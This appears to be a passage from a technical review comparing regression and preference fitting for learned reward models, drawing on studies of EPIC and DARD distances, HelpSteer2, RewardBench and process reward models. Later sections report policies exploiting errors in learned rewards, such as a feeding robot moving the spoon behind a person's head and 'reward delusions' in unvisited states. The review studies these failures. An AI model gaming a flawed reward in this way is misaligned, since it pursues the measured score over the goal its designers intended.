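An appendix repeats the EPIC measurements with four deliberately unsuitable coverage distributions. Regression remains closer to the true reward than preference learning under three of them, but is much further from it under the fourth.

| Transitions used for the measurement | Regression | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions and next states from a random policy, shuffled independently | 128 | 147 |
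| States and next states drawn from a bell curve, actions drawn uniformly | 398 | 433 |
| A policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal | 206 | 349 |
| Random actions inside a tiny square away from the goal | 705 | 463 |

These are mean distances multiplied by 1,000. The upper ends of their intervals are 129 and 148 for the shuffled transitions, and 706 and 464 for the tiny square.

The distances can be converted back into correlations with the true reward. On ordinary transitions from a random policy, the correlation is 0.997 for regression and 0.991 for preferences. Inside the square, it falls to about 0.01 for regression and 0.57 for preferences.

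Both correlations probably fall because the true reward hardly changes within the square, which is 0.09 units wide and 0.5 units from the goal. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.07. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across the maze, the correlation is 0.998. In a region where the true reward's standard deviation is only 0.01, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.14.

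This doesn't explain why regression fell further. The reason may be that squared error barely penalizes a network for missing tiny differences in reward. An error-free comparison has the same label whether the gap is tiny or large, so preference fitting still penalizes a network somewhat for putting similar segments in the wrong order. Chance could also explain the result, since the table describes one fitted model of each kind. Policies trained on this regression model did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, so its errors inside the square did little harm.

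### The objection that EPIC uses impossible transitions

To remove shaping, EPIC needs rewards for moves between random pairs of states, and many of these moves can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Training data contains no such moves, so a reward model's output for one is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC would count that output as an error even though no policy could make the move.

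Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose next states that could follow from the current one, but is otherwise almost the same as EPIC. DARD therefore ignores most errors on impossible transitions, but it assumes that the environment will keep working the same way. EPIC doesn't assume this, so it also counts errors on transitions that are impossible now but could become possible if the environment changed.

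They tested both distances on a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls and on Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. They trained two reward models by regression on single steps, one with ordinary transitions and the other with shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses. They trained a third on synthetic preferences. The table gives distances on transitions from a random policy, again multiplied by 1,000. Higher returns are better.

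| Reward used | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Regression | 28 | 690 | 12.0 | 50 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Regression, shuffled transitions | 12 | 14 | 11.9 | 31 | 27 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 64 | 165 | 32.8 |

In the balls task, the reward learned by ordinary regression was almost as far from the true reward, by EPIC distance, as an unrelated reward would be, yet policies trained on it did well. Training on shuffled transitions cut the distance from 690 to 14 and left the return almost unchanged, so the large distance came mostly from impossible transitions. On the robot arm, EPIC ranked preferences slightly ahead of regression, although regression led to far better policies. DARD ranked the two methods correctly on both tasks.

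Regression's clearest win in these experiments was also on the robot arm. Wulfe and colleagues repeated the whole process five times, from data collection to policy training, and the standard errors of 1.3 and 5.0 are small compared with the gap of about 50 between the two methods.

But the two methods may not have had the same target. The regression models learned the true reward plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal. The paper says in one place that the preference labels came from the true return, and in another that all the learned models used the shaped reward. If only regression received shaping, it had extra guidance. This could matter in the balls task, where training directly on the shaped reward raised the return from 9.6 to 12.0. Shaping is a less likely explanation for the robot arm result, because training directly on the shaped reward gave 78.4, no better than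 training on the original reward.

Small errors dominate DARD's local comparisons when neighbouring transitions have almost identical rewards, as they do on PointMaze. DARD gave a regression-fitted reward there a distance of 195, while EPIC gave it 15. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, DARD's distance fell to 16. This supports the explanation above for the low correlations inside the tiny square.

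Regression also led to worse policies in Wulfe and colleagues' PointMaze experiment than in the earlier one by Gleave and colleagues. With the original time step, policies trained on the regression reward had an average return of −8.0, compared with −5.5 in the earlier experiment, although policies trained on the true reward did slightly better than before (−4.7 against −5.2). Wulfe and colleagues report that they could not exactly reproduce the earlier returns for learned rewards. Regression's near-perfect result in the earlier experiment may therefore depend on details of the training.

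### How much labelled data each method received

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they controlled for different things. The table gives the number of labels used for each result. In the last three rows, the number of comparisons is estimated from the number of steps and the segment length, assuming each segment appears in one pair.

| Task | Labels for regression | Labels for preferences | Which did better |
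|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 700 segment totals | 700 comparisons | Preferences |
| Atari games | 5,500 segment totals | 5,500 comparisons | Neither consistently |
| Maze | 10 million single-step rewards | About 500,000 comparisons | Regression on distance, preferences on return with the wall moved |
| Bouncing balls | 2 million single-step rewards | About 40,000 comparisons | Regression |
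| Robot arm | 4 million single-step rewards | About 133,000 comparisons | Regression |

In the maze, both models used the same network design and drew transitions from the same source. Gleave and colleagues gave regression twice as many steps because it improved slowly, and stopped preference fitting when more data brought little benefit. Those choices are reasonable for obtaining two good reward models, but they prevent the comparison from showing which method learns from less data. In the balls and robot-arm tasks, both methods started from equally large sets of recorded transitions. Regression received a number for every step, while preference fitting received at most one bit for every pair of segments.

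Giving both methods the same number of labels makes sense when people supply the labels, because each one takes time. When code computes the reward, single-step labels take almost no effort to produce, so discarding most of them would handicap regression for no practical reason. The last three rows are therefore closer to what an experimenter with a known task reward would face.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the loss by training both methods on the same pairs of segments. Regression would use each segment's total reward, and the preference method would use a comparison computed from those totals. Rescaling the totals and tuning each method separately would test whether regression did poorly on the robot tasks because of the size of the rewards.

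### Adding preference strength to comparisons

A label can also contain more information than a binary preference but less than an exact score. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by preference strength, then trains the reward model to reproduce both that order and the preferences themselves. The strengths can come from rater agreement, response times or, in a simulation, differences in true return.

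The method treats the predicted reward gap for each comparison as a score and adds an item with a score of 0 at the bottom of the list. It then fits a *Plackett-Luce model*, which builds a ranking by choosing one item at a time from those that remain. The probability of choosing an item is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all remaining items.

Suppose the first of two comparisons shows a stronger preference than the second. If the reward model predicts gaps of 2 and 1, the probability of the correct ranking is:

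e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.49

If the model predicts gaps of 1 and 2, the probability falls to 0.22. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases because both models predict the right winners with the same pair of gaps. For a list with one comparison, the new loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared the new method with the standard one on three simulated robots and a task where a car merges onto a highway. They followed the methodology of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a 2025 paper by Metz and colleagues. They gave each method 5,000 comparisons, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and averaged the results over five runs. Preference strength came from differences in true return, so the new method had more information per comparison than the standard one.

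The added strengths generally improved the reward model's accuracy and the resulting policies. But many of the differences fell within the confidence intervals, and the researchers describe these experiments as small. They used the Bradley-Terry model as the baseline for the control tasks, so these results don't show whether ranking the gaps works better than regression on their actual sizes.

A separate test on artificial data does include regression. The researchers simulated raters who answer faster when their preference is stronger, and fitted one model by regression on the response times. In one version all groups of comparisons had the same speed, and in the other each group had a random speed that the regression model wasn't given. The table shows averages over 100 runs with no other noise. Each cell gives the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the reward gaps, then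 the accuracy in predicting choices.

| Method | Same speed in every group | Different speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.52, 77% | 0.53, 78% |
| Regression on response times | 0.70, 83% | 0.23, 64% |
| ResponseRank | 0.66, 82% | 0.67, 82% |

Regression did slightly better when the numbers had the same meaning in every group and it used the right formula to interpret them. It did worst when the scale varied between groups. ResponseRank avoided this problem by ranking comparisons only within each group. A reward computed by code has the same scale everywhere, so this failure shouldn't affect regression on a known task reward.

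### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Both methods in these experiments produce a reward model, which assumes that a single number can represent how good each behaviour is. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that cannot be represented this way.

In one of their examples, a rater judges a robot on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. Suppose behaviour A scores 3, 2 and 1 on these features, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. The rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three comparisons, each counted once, gives all three behaviours the same reward.

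Their alternative trains a policy on the preferences without first converting them into rewards. It uses a *preference margin*, which measures how strongly one state and action is preferred to another, to search for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They prove that such a policy exists under standard conditions on the environment and can choose its actions from the current state alone.

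A known task reward can't produce a cycle like this one, because its numbers put all behaviours in a consistent order. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that if the margin is the difference between two true rewards, the best policies are exactly those for the original reward. In theory, then, preferences that include the margin lose no information needed to identify the best policy.

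## Do the findings carry over to language models?

A reward model for a language model usually scores a whole response at once. The response is like a segment that covers an entire episode, so its score does not have to be divided between steps.

This also makes the undetermined constant in preference fitting harmless. Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, but it never changes which response to a prompt is best.

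Other changes make fitting harder. Most prompts have no known reward, so the labels come from people or from another model. Comparisons are also scarce. Each response usually appears in only one, so 10,000 responses give 5,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that estimating a separate score for each of N responses would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or roughly 92,000 here, ignoring constants.

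### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) knew of no public dataset with suitable human ratings and preferences for the same responses, so they released one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses. They rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie.

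Three to five people labelled most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

The preferences contained information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons computed from a known reward can't add such information, because equal rewards give a tie.

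Wang and colleagues fitted all their reward models on top of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The regression models minimised squared error on the ratings, which ran from 0 to 4. For preferences, they tried three losses. Let Δ be the predicted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, m the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), and σ the logistic function:

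- **Ordinary Bradley-Terry:** −log σ(Δ)
- **Margin:** −log σ(Δ − m)
- **Scaled:** −m log σ(Δ)

Suppose annotators called one response much better than the other (m = 3) and the model predicts a gap of 1 in the right direction. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss pushes the gap beyond 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model the pair three times.

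They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that the model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Method | Fitted from the base model | Fitted from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
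| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression on helpfulness and the scaled preference loss scored almost the same when both started from the base model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. Ordinary Bradley-Terry, which ignores the strength of each preference, scored 1.5 points below regression.

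These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. A score of 93% on 2,985 equally weighted items has a standard error of about half a point. When the researchers removed 42 training prompts that shared some wording with the benchmark, the score of their 93.7 model fell to 93.3, a bigger change than the gap between regression and the scaled loss. Data cleaning mattered more, since keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score by a full point.

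The methods were also imperfectly matched. Their filtering differed, and regression made two passes over its data while preference fitting made one, because more passes caused overfitting. For every method, the researchers tried three learning rates and several saved versions of the model, then reported the best RewardBench score. This probably makes all the scores slightly too high and could change the order of close ones.

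### Regression first, preferences second

The right-hand column of the table shows the most literal case of pretraining a reward model by regression. The researchers fitted a model to the helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the preferences. Starting from the regression model improved the results of all three preference losses by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but only the scaled loss ended above the regression model's own score of 93.0. Moving the weights further in the direction they had changed during the second stage raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

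Reversing the two stages gave 92.2, which is worse than regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the outputs. Their preference-fitted rewards ran from about −35 to 5, so a response rated 3 might start with a predicted reward of −15 and a squared error of 324. Rescaling the outputs before the second stage would test this explanation.

Regression may have helped because it gave preference fitting a better starting point, or because the model was trained on two kinds of label. One experiment favours the second explanation. Its second stage used pairs converted from the ratings instead of the separately collected preferences, and the score was 92.9, no better than before that stage.

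This matters for experiments with a known reward, where computed comparisons resemble the converted ratings. If the model has already learned the reward values well, comparisons computed from those values probably won't add much.

There is also a mathematical reason why a good regression model should already predict preferences fairly well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing the squared error of individual scores also reduces an upper bound on the error in pairwise preferences. In a simple version of the argument, if the mean squared error is E, the predicted gap between the scores of two randomly chosen responses is wrong by at most 2√E on average. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the predicted preference probability is wrong by at most √E/2 on average, or 0.1 when E is 0.04.

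The reverse is not true, because a model can predict every preference correctly and still have the wrong additive constant.

### Fitting differences instead of raw scores

Ordinary preference fitting differs from regression in two ways: it compares responses to the same prompt, and it discards the size of the gap between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied the effect of comparing without discarding anything. They gave two methods the same numerical rewards. One was ordinary regression. The other regressed on differences, minimising this quantity over pairs of responses y and y′ to the same prompt x:

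[ (r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) − (r − r′) ]²

Here r and r′ are the rewards observed for the two responses.

To see why this could help, suppose the responses to an easy prompt have rewards of 8 and 9, and those to a hard prompt have rewards of 2 and 3. A model that learns only which prompt is easy can predict 8.5 for both responses to the easy prompt and 2.5 for both responses to the hard one. This explains 97% of the variance in the rewards, but it doesn't separate the better response to each prompt from the worse one. Learning the difficulty doesn't improve the fit in regression on differences, because difficulty cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

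The theory assumes that the true reward is the sum of a function the model can represent and an arbitrary number for each prompt. Regression on differences removes this number, along with any bias it causes. But differences contain little information if most responses to a prompt are about equally good, whereas ordinary regression can also learn by comparing responses to different prompts. For linear models, Lee, Kim and colleagues find that neither method is always better.

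When the reward in the simulations had no prompt-dependent part, ordinary regression had lower regret at every setting where a prompt could have responses of different value. When responses to the same prompt rarely differed in value and the prompt-dependent part grew, regression on differences had lower regret.

They then sampled 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a small Llama model and scored them with three existing reward models. They fitted linear models to fixed numerical representations of the responses on 800 of the prompts and tested them on the other 200. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, regression on differences had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%.

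A full neural network may represent a prompt's difficulty better than a linear model does, and that would shrink this advantage. HelpSteer2 also has only two responses per prompt, far fewer than 64.

An experimenter who knows the reward can get this benefit without forming pairs. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the rewards and the predictions, then minimising squared error, gives the same fit as regression on all the pairwise differences. Regression may therefore offer some of the advantage that researchers attribute to preferences.

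### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the gaps between rewards right. They call a learned reward *order-consistent* if it ranks every pair of responses as the true reward does. It is then an increasing function of the true reward, as squaring is for positive numbers.

An order-consistent reward is enough for *best-of-N sampling*, where a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, because any order-consistent reward picks the same response.

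It is not always enough for reinforcement learning. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under a standard penalty gives each response a probability proportional to:

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the initial probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. If three responses start out equally likely and β is 5, the true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 from the earlier example give the middle response a final probability of 13%. Learned rewards of 0, 5 and 10 give it 24%, although they rank the responses in the same order.

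Sun and colleagues require only that a reward model rank responses in the right order, so they propose a simpler alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. They split up each pair, label the preferred response a winner and the other a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single response. They then use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

These log-odds reflect how often a response beats its typical opponents. A response that faced others of equal quality would score about 0, whether they were all excellent or all poor. This is not a problem when ranking responses to the same prompt. The method also works with any classifier, including decision trees.

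To compare the two methods, Sun and colleagues used responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. They varied how sensitive its choices were to the reward gap, so that between 5% and 38% of 40,000 labels were wrong, mostly for pairs with similar rewards. They fitted small models to fixed representations of the text and measured the true reward from best-of-500 sampling.

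The Bradley-Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers lost less performance and began to do better. In tests at a fixed, fairly high level of noise, they also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

Neither method used numerical rewards, so this doesn't show how regression would respond to noise. Comparisons computed strictly from a known reward have no errors, so they most closely match the conditions where Bradley-Terry did better.

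Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Their theory predicts fewer labelling errors for these pairs because the two responses differ more in reward on average. In one of their examples with normally distributed rewards, 67% of same-prompt labels are correct. Comparing across prompts raises this to 73% if the average reward varies as much between prompts as rewards vary between responses to one prompt.

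In the experiments, cross-prompt comparisons improved best-of-500 results, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. This result is more relevant to synthetic preferences than to human ones, because a reward model can score any two texts on one scale, while a person may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a correct sum.

### When a program can check the answer

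In mathematics and coding tasks, the task reward is again known. A checker compares the final answer with a reference or runs tests on the code, then outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two ways to fit a reward model to these labels. One predicts correctness directly by minimising:

−[ c log σ(r̂) + (1 − c) log(1 − σ(r̂)) ]

Here c is the checker's label and r̂ is the model's score for the response. Like the classifiers for sparse rewards described earlier, the model would ideally predict the true probability, in this case the probability that the response is correct. The other method pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

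A reward model trained to predict correctness can use every labelled response, but it can also lower its loss by learning which problems are hard. If a policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a model that predicts from difficulty alone has a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time, yet it can't choose between two answers to the same problem.

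Pairing removes that shortcut, but it needs at least one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight sampled answers have a 66% chance of all being wrong, in which case the problem provides no pairs.

Pairs also never compare two correct answers. A model could score two correct answers 5 and 1, and an incorrect answer 0, and still rank every training pair correctly. A policy trained on these scores would gain 4 points by switching from the lower-scored correct answer to the higher-scored one, but only 1 point by replacing the incorrect answer with the lower-scored correct one. Direct prediction pushes both correct answers towards the same high probability.

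The available experiments mostly favour fitting to preference pairs. Lee, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled maths experiment in which a reward model guided a search over possible solutions. Fitting binary preferences led to more correct final answers than regression on the values, with both a linear model and a small neural network. The survey also cites a 2024 comparison in which Bradley-Terry gave the best reward model for whole answers. However, it cites this while discussing other pairwise losses, so the result may have little bearing on direct prediction.

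In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that score each step of a solution. In a widely used dataset of human-labelled maths steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. The researchers argue that training models to predict such unbalanced labels directly makes them too likely to rate incorrect steps as correct. One existing model correctly classified 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

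In a simulation, two identical networks trained on the same pairs of correct and incorrect steps, one with each loss. The pairwise network ranked close pairs more accurately. The full method cut the rate at which a model accepted incorrect steps from 69.3% to 47.1% on one benchmark. But it also added many new training pairs and presented them in order of difficulty, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the loss alone.

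They also show why accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability p, and a reward model labels each answer good or bad. If it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction α of the incorrect ones, best-of-N sampling picks a correct answer with a probability that approaches this limit as N grows:

p / [p + (1 − p)α]

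With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, the limit is 68%, no matter how many answers the policy writes. If the model rejects half the correct answers but never accepts an incorrect one, the probability still approaches 100%.

An exact checker has no such limit. If it is available throughout training, a reward model fitted to its scores adds errors and can't add information about correctness, though it might speed up learning by increasing the spread of rewards. A fitted model is most useful for new problems with no reference answer, or for scoring unfinished solutions.

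Checkers can make mistakes too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) verified every maths item in their *RewardBench 2* benchmark by hand because programs that extract final answers are brittle. A checker that rejects a right answer in an unusual format mostly wastes a good sample, but one that accepts a wrong answer can lead the policy to produce more wrong answers like it.

### Does a higher benchmark score mean a better policy?

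By late 2024, the best reward models scored about 94% on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues made a harder version with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests for the problem with the scores of 5, 1 and 0 above, by checking whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

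The table shows some of the results from 2025. Judges are general language models or specialised ones that assess responses in text.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 50.6 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Malik and colleagues' best 70B model | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 |

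The top-ranked model had only eight billion parameters, so size did not decide the ranking. We can't tell from the ranking which loss is best, because the models also differ in their training data and in the language models they started from. Malik and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss, which they call the canonical formulation, for all the models they trained themselves. Two models trained by regression, ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, were also among the top models on the original benchmark, according to Wang and colleagues.

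The starting model and the data made a large difference even when the loss was held fixed. On maths, reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Combining two preference datasets gave a better average score than using either alone. Eight of the 18 best models were trained on the data twice, although Wang and colleagues found that a second pass harmed their preference-fitted models.

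Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, on seven tests that included maths, code and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark average and its average result on these tests was 0.87. The *RM-Bench* paper (2024) also found that reward models scoring higher on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N gains on maths and code.

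Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of how well reinforcement learning worked. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, to train policies on 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged around 60.

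Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. Performance fell sharply when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of reinforcement learning.

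The difference makes sense because best-of-N sampling only requires the reward model to rank a fixed policy's responses correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how spread out the rewards are, and the policy's responses change during training.

The near-tie between regression and preferences on HelpSteer2 doesn't show that they would train equally good policies, and Wang and colleagues did not compare policies trained on the two under matched conditions. They ran PPO with their best combined model and with an older regression model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts judged by GPT-4, the combined model raised the policy's score from 55.7 to 58.6, while the regression model lowered it to 49.3. But the older model was built on an earlier version of Llama and scored only 88.8 on RewardBench, so the fitting method may not explain the difference. Replacing PPO with REINFORCE,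 a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, made an even larger difference, raising the score with the combined model from 58.6 to 85.0. A fair test would build both reward models on the same language model and train policies with the same algorithm, tuned equally well for each.

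## Can a reward model fitted in advance train a new policy?

A reward model fitted in advance can train a new policy, as the maze and robot-arm results showed, but high accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee that it will. This is because the test data usually comes from the same behaviours as the fitting data, while a new policy behaves differently. Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*.

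A new policy's behaviour can differ from the reward model's training data both early and late in training. The policy starts by acting almost at random, and data from an expert includes few of the mistakes it makes at this stage. Later, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be behaviour that no earlier agent produced.

Training also tends to find the reward model's worst errors. Suppose good behaviour is worth 1, and there are 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours worth 0. If the model's errors on these are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest score among them will be about 1.3 on average. If the policy finds the behaviour with that score, training will favour it over the good one, although a random test would probably miss it.

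### Exact labels and expert data

The gridworld network that gave a reward whenever no goal was visible was trained on error-free labels. Michaud and colleagues first suspected this rule from a *saliency map*, which shows how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. The true rule needs one image from before the move, to locate the goal, and one from after it, to check whether the agent is covering that spot, but the network's output depended almost entirely on the second image.

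The researchers then tested their suspicion on the handmade grids described earlier, which had either no goal or two. They also tried a grid with many goals, where the correct reward was 1 but the network output a large negative number.

The outputs also suggest why policies trained on this reward still did well with two goals. In that grid, the network gave slightly negative rewards for ordinary steps and about 0 for reaching a goal. Both numbers were wrong, but reaching a goal still earned more than an ordinary step.

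Michaud and colleagues also fitted reward models by regression in two Atari games, where the true reward was 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. They blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball's position affected the prediction most. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the score display affected it most.

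This happened because Breakout updates its score display one step after the reward, which is too late to help the network. Seaquest updates it immediately, and the network sees the last four frames, so it only has to detect that the digits have changed. Hiding the score left the Breakout model's output unchanged but made the Seaquest model's output much noisier.

The researchers then trained new policies for 10 million steps on the true reward and on the learned one. They had fitted all the reward models with the score visible.

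| Game | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Reading the score display can't explain the whole shortfall, because the Breakout model followed the ball and its policies did just as badly relative to the true reward. Hiding the score also lowered the returns of policies trained on the true reward, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest, even though that reward doesn't depend on the display. The returns have no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

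The labels had no noise, so noise can't explain the shortfall either. The expert data is a plausible cause, since good Breakout players rarely miss the ball and the model therefore saw few of the misses that beginners constantly make. But the rewards were also sparse, which makes them hard to fit, and Michaud and colleagues did not fit a second model on beginners' play for comparison.

### Accurate preference models that train bad policies

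Preference-fitted models can fail in a similar way. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied three simulated-robot tasks with known rewards. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce good and bad behaviour, then computed 52,326 preferences from the true reward. The table shows the accuracy of the fitted models and the success rates of new policies, averaged over three seeds.

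| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault, because it found behaviour that scored well under the learned reward. In all three tasks, the failed policies earned a higher total learned reward than the policies trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, for example, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4.

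In the feeding task, most of the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the model learned to reward a lower *signed* difference in their positions. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows while the signed difference keeps falling, so the model rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

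In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policies but raised test accuracy only slightly. Elsewhere in the study, some models with over 99% test accuracy still failed to produce good policies.

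The reward model's inputs therefore matter, as do its labels and the behaviour in its data. The score display in Seaquest is another input that predicts the reward without causing it. Tien and colleagues also found that noisy preferences and missing relevant inputs could make these failures worse.

### Why training one agent for longer can hurt the next

When researchers train a reward model alongside a policy, they often judge the reward model by that policy's performance. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that this doesn't show whether the reward model would work for another agent. They call the first policy the *sampler*, because its behaviour supplies the segments for comparison. They test the reward model by freezing it and training a new, randomly initialised policy on it, a process they call *relearning*.

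Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. They fitted each reward model to 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

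More training improved the samplers but made the new policies worse. The true reward was an essentially linear function of the model's inputs, so this failure can occur even when the task is simple.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data covered too narrow a range of behaviour. With 8 million steps in total, the sampler trains for 160,000 steps between rounds, compared with 20,000 when the total is 1 million, so it gets past its early, poor behaviour in fewer rounds. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, most segments had high true rewards, while one from a 1-million-step run covered the range more evenly. A reward model fitted to the 8-million-step data has little information about how to improve from poor behaviour to good, which a new policy has to do first.

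This explanation is a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in every task. In a 10-by-10 gridworld, longer sampler training did not noticeably harm the new policies, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one began to rise after 400,000 steps. The researchers suggest that in a task this small, the sampler either finds the best policy or explores too little for reward learning to work at all, with few results in between.

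Another gridworld, 20 squares by 20, showed what can happen in places the sampler rarely visits. A wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside room.

Over 20 seeds, some policies trained on a single reward network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble made almost no difference to the samplers, so an experimenter who looked only at the samplers would have missed its benefit.

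McKinney and colleagues found that single networks sometimes predicted very high rewards in the outside room, and they call these predictions "reward delusions". Averaging several networks lowered them. In the example with 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours, averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.18. The highest score would then be about 0.6, below the score of 1 for good behaviour.

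### What happens when all the labels come from beginners

The HalfCheetah data contained too little poor behaviour. Christiano and colleagues ran an experiment with the opposite problem, collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. They used 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and averaged the results over five runs. On Atari, they used 5,000 synthetic labels and averaged over three runs.

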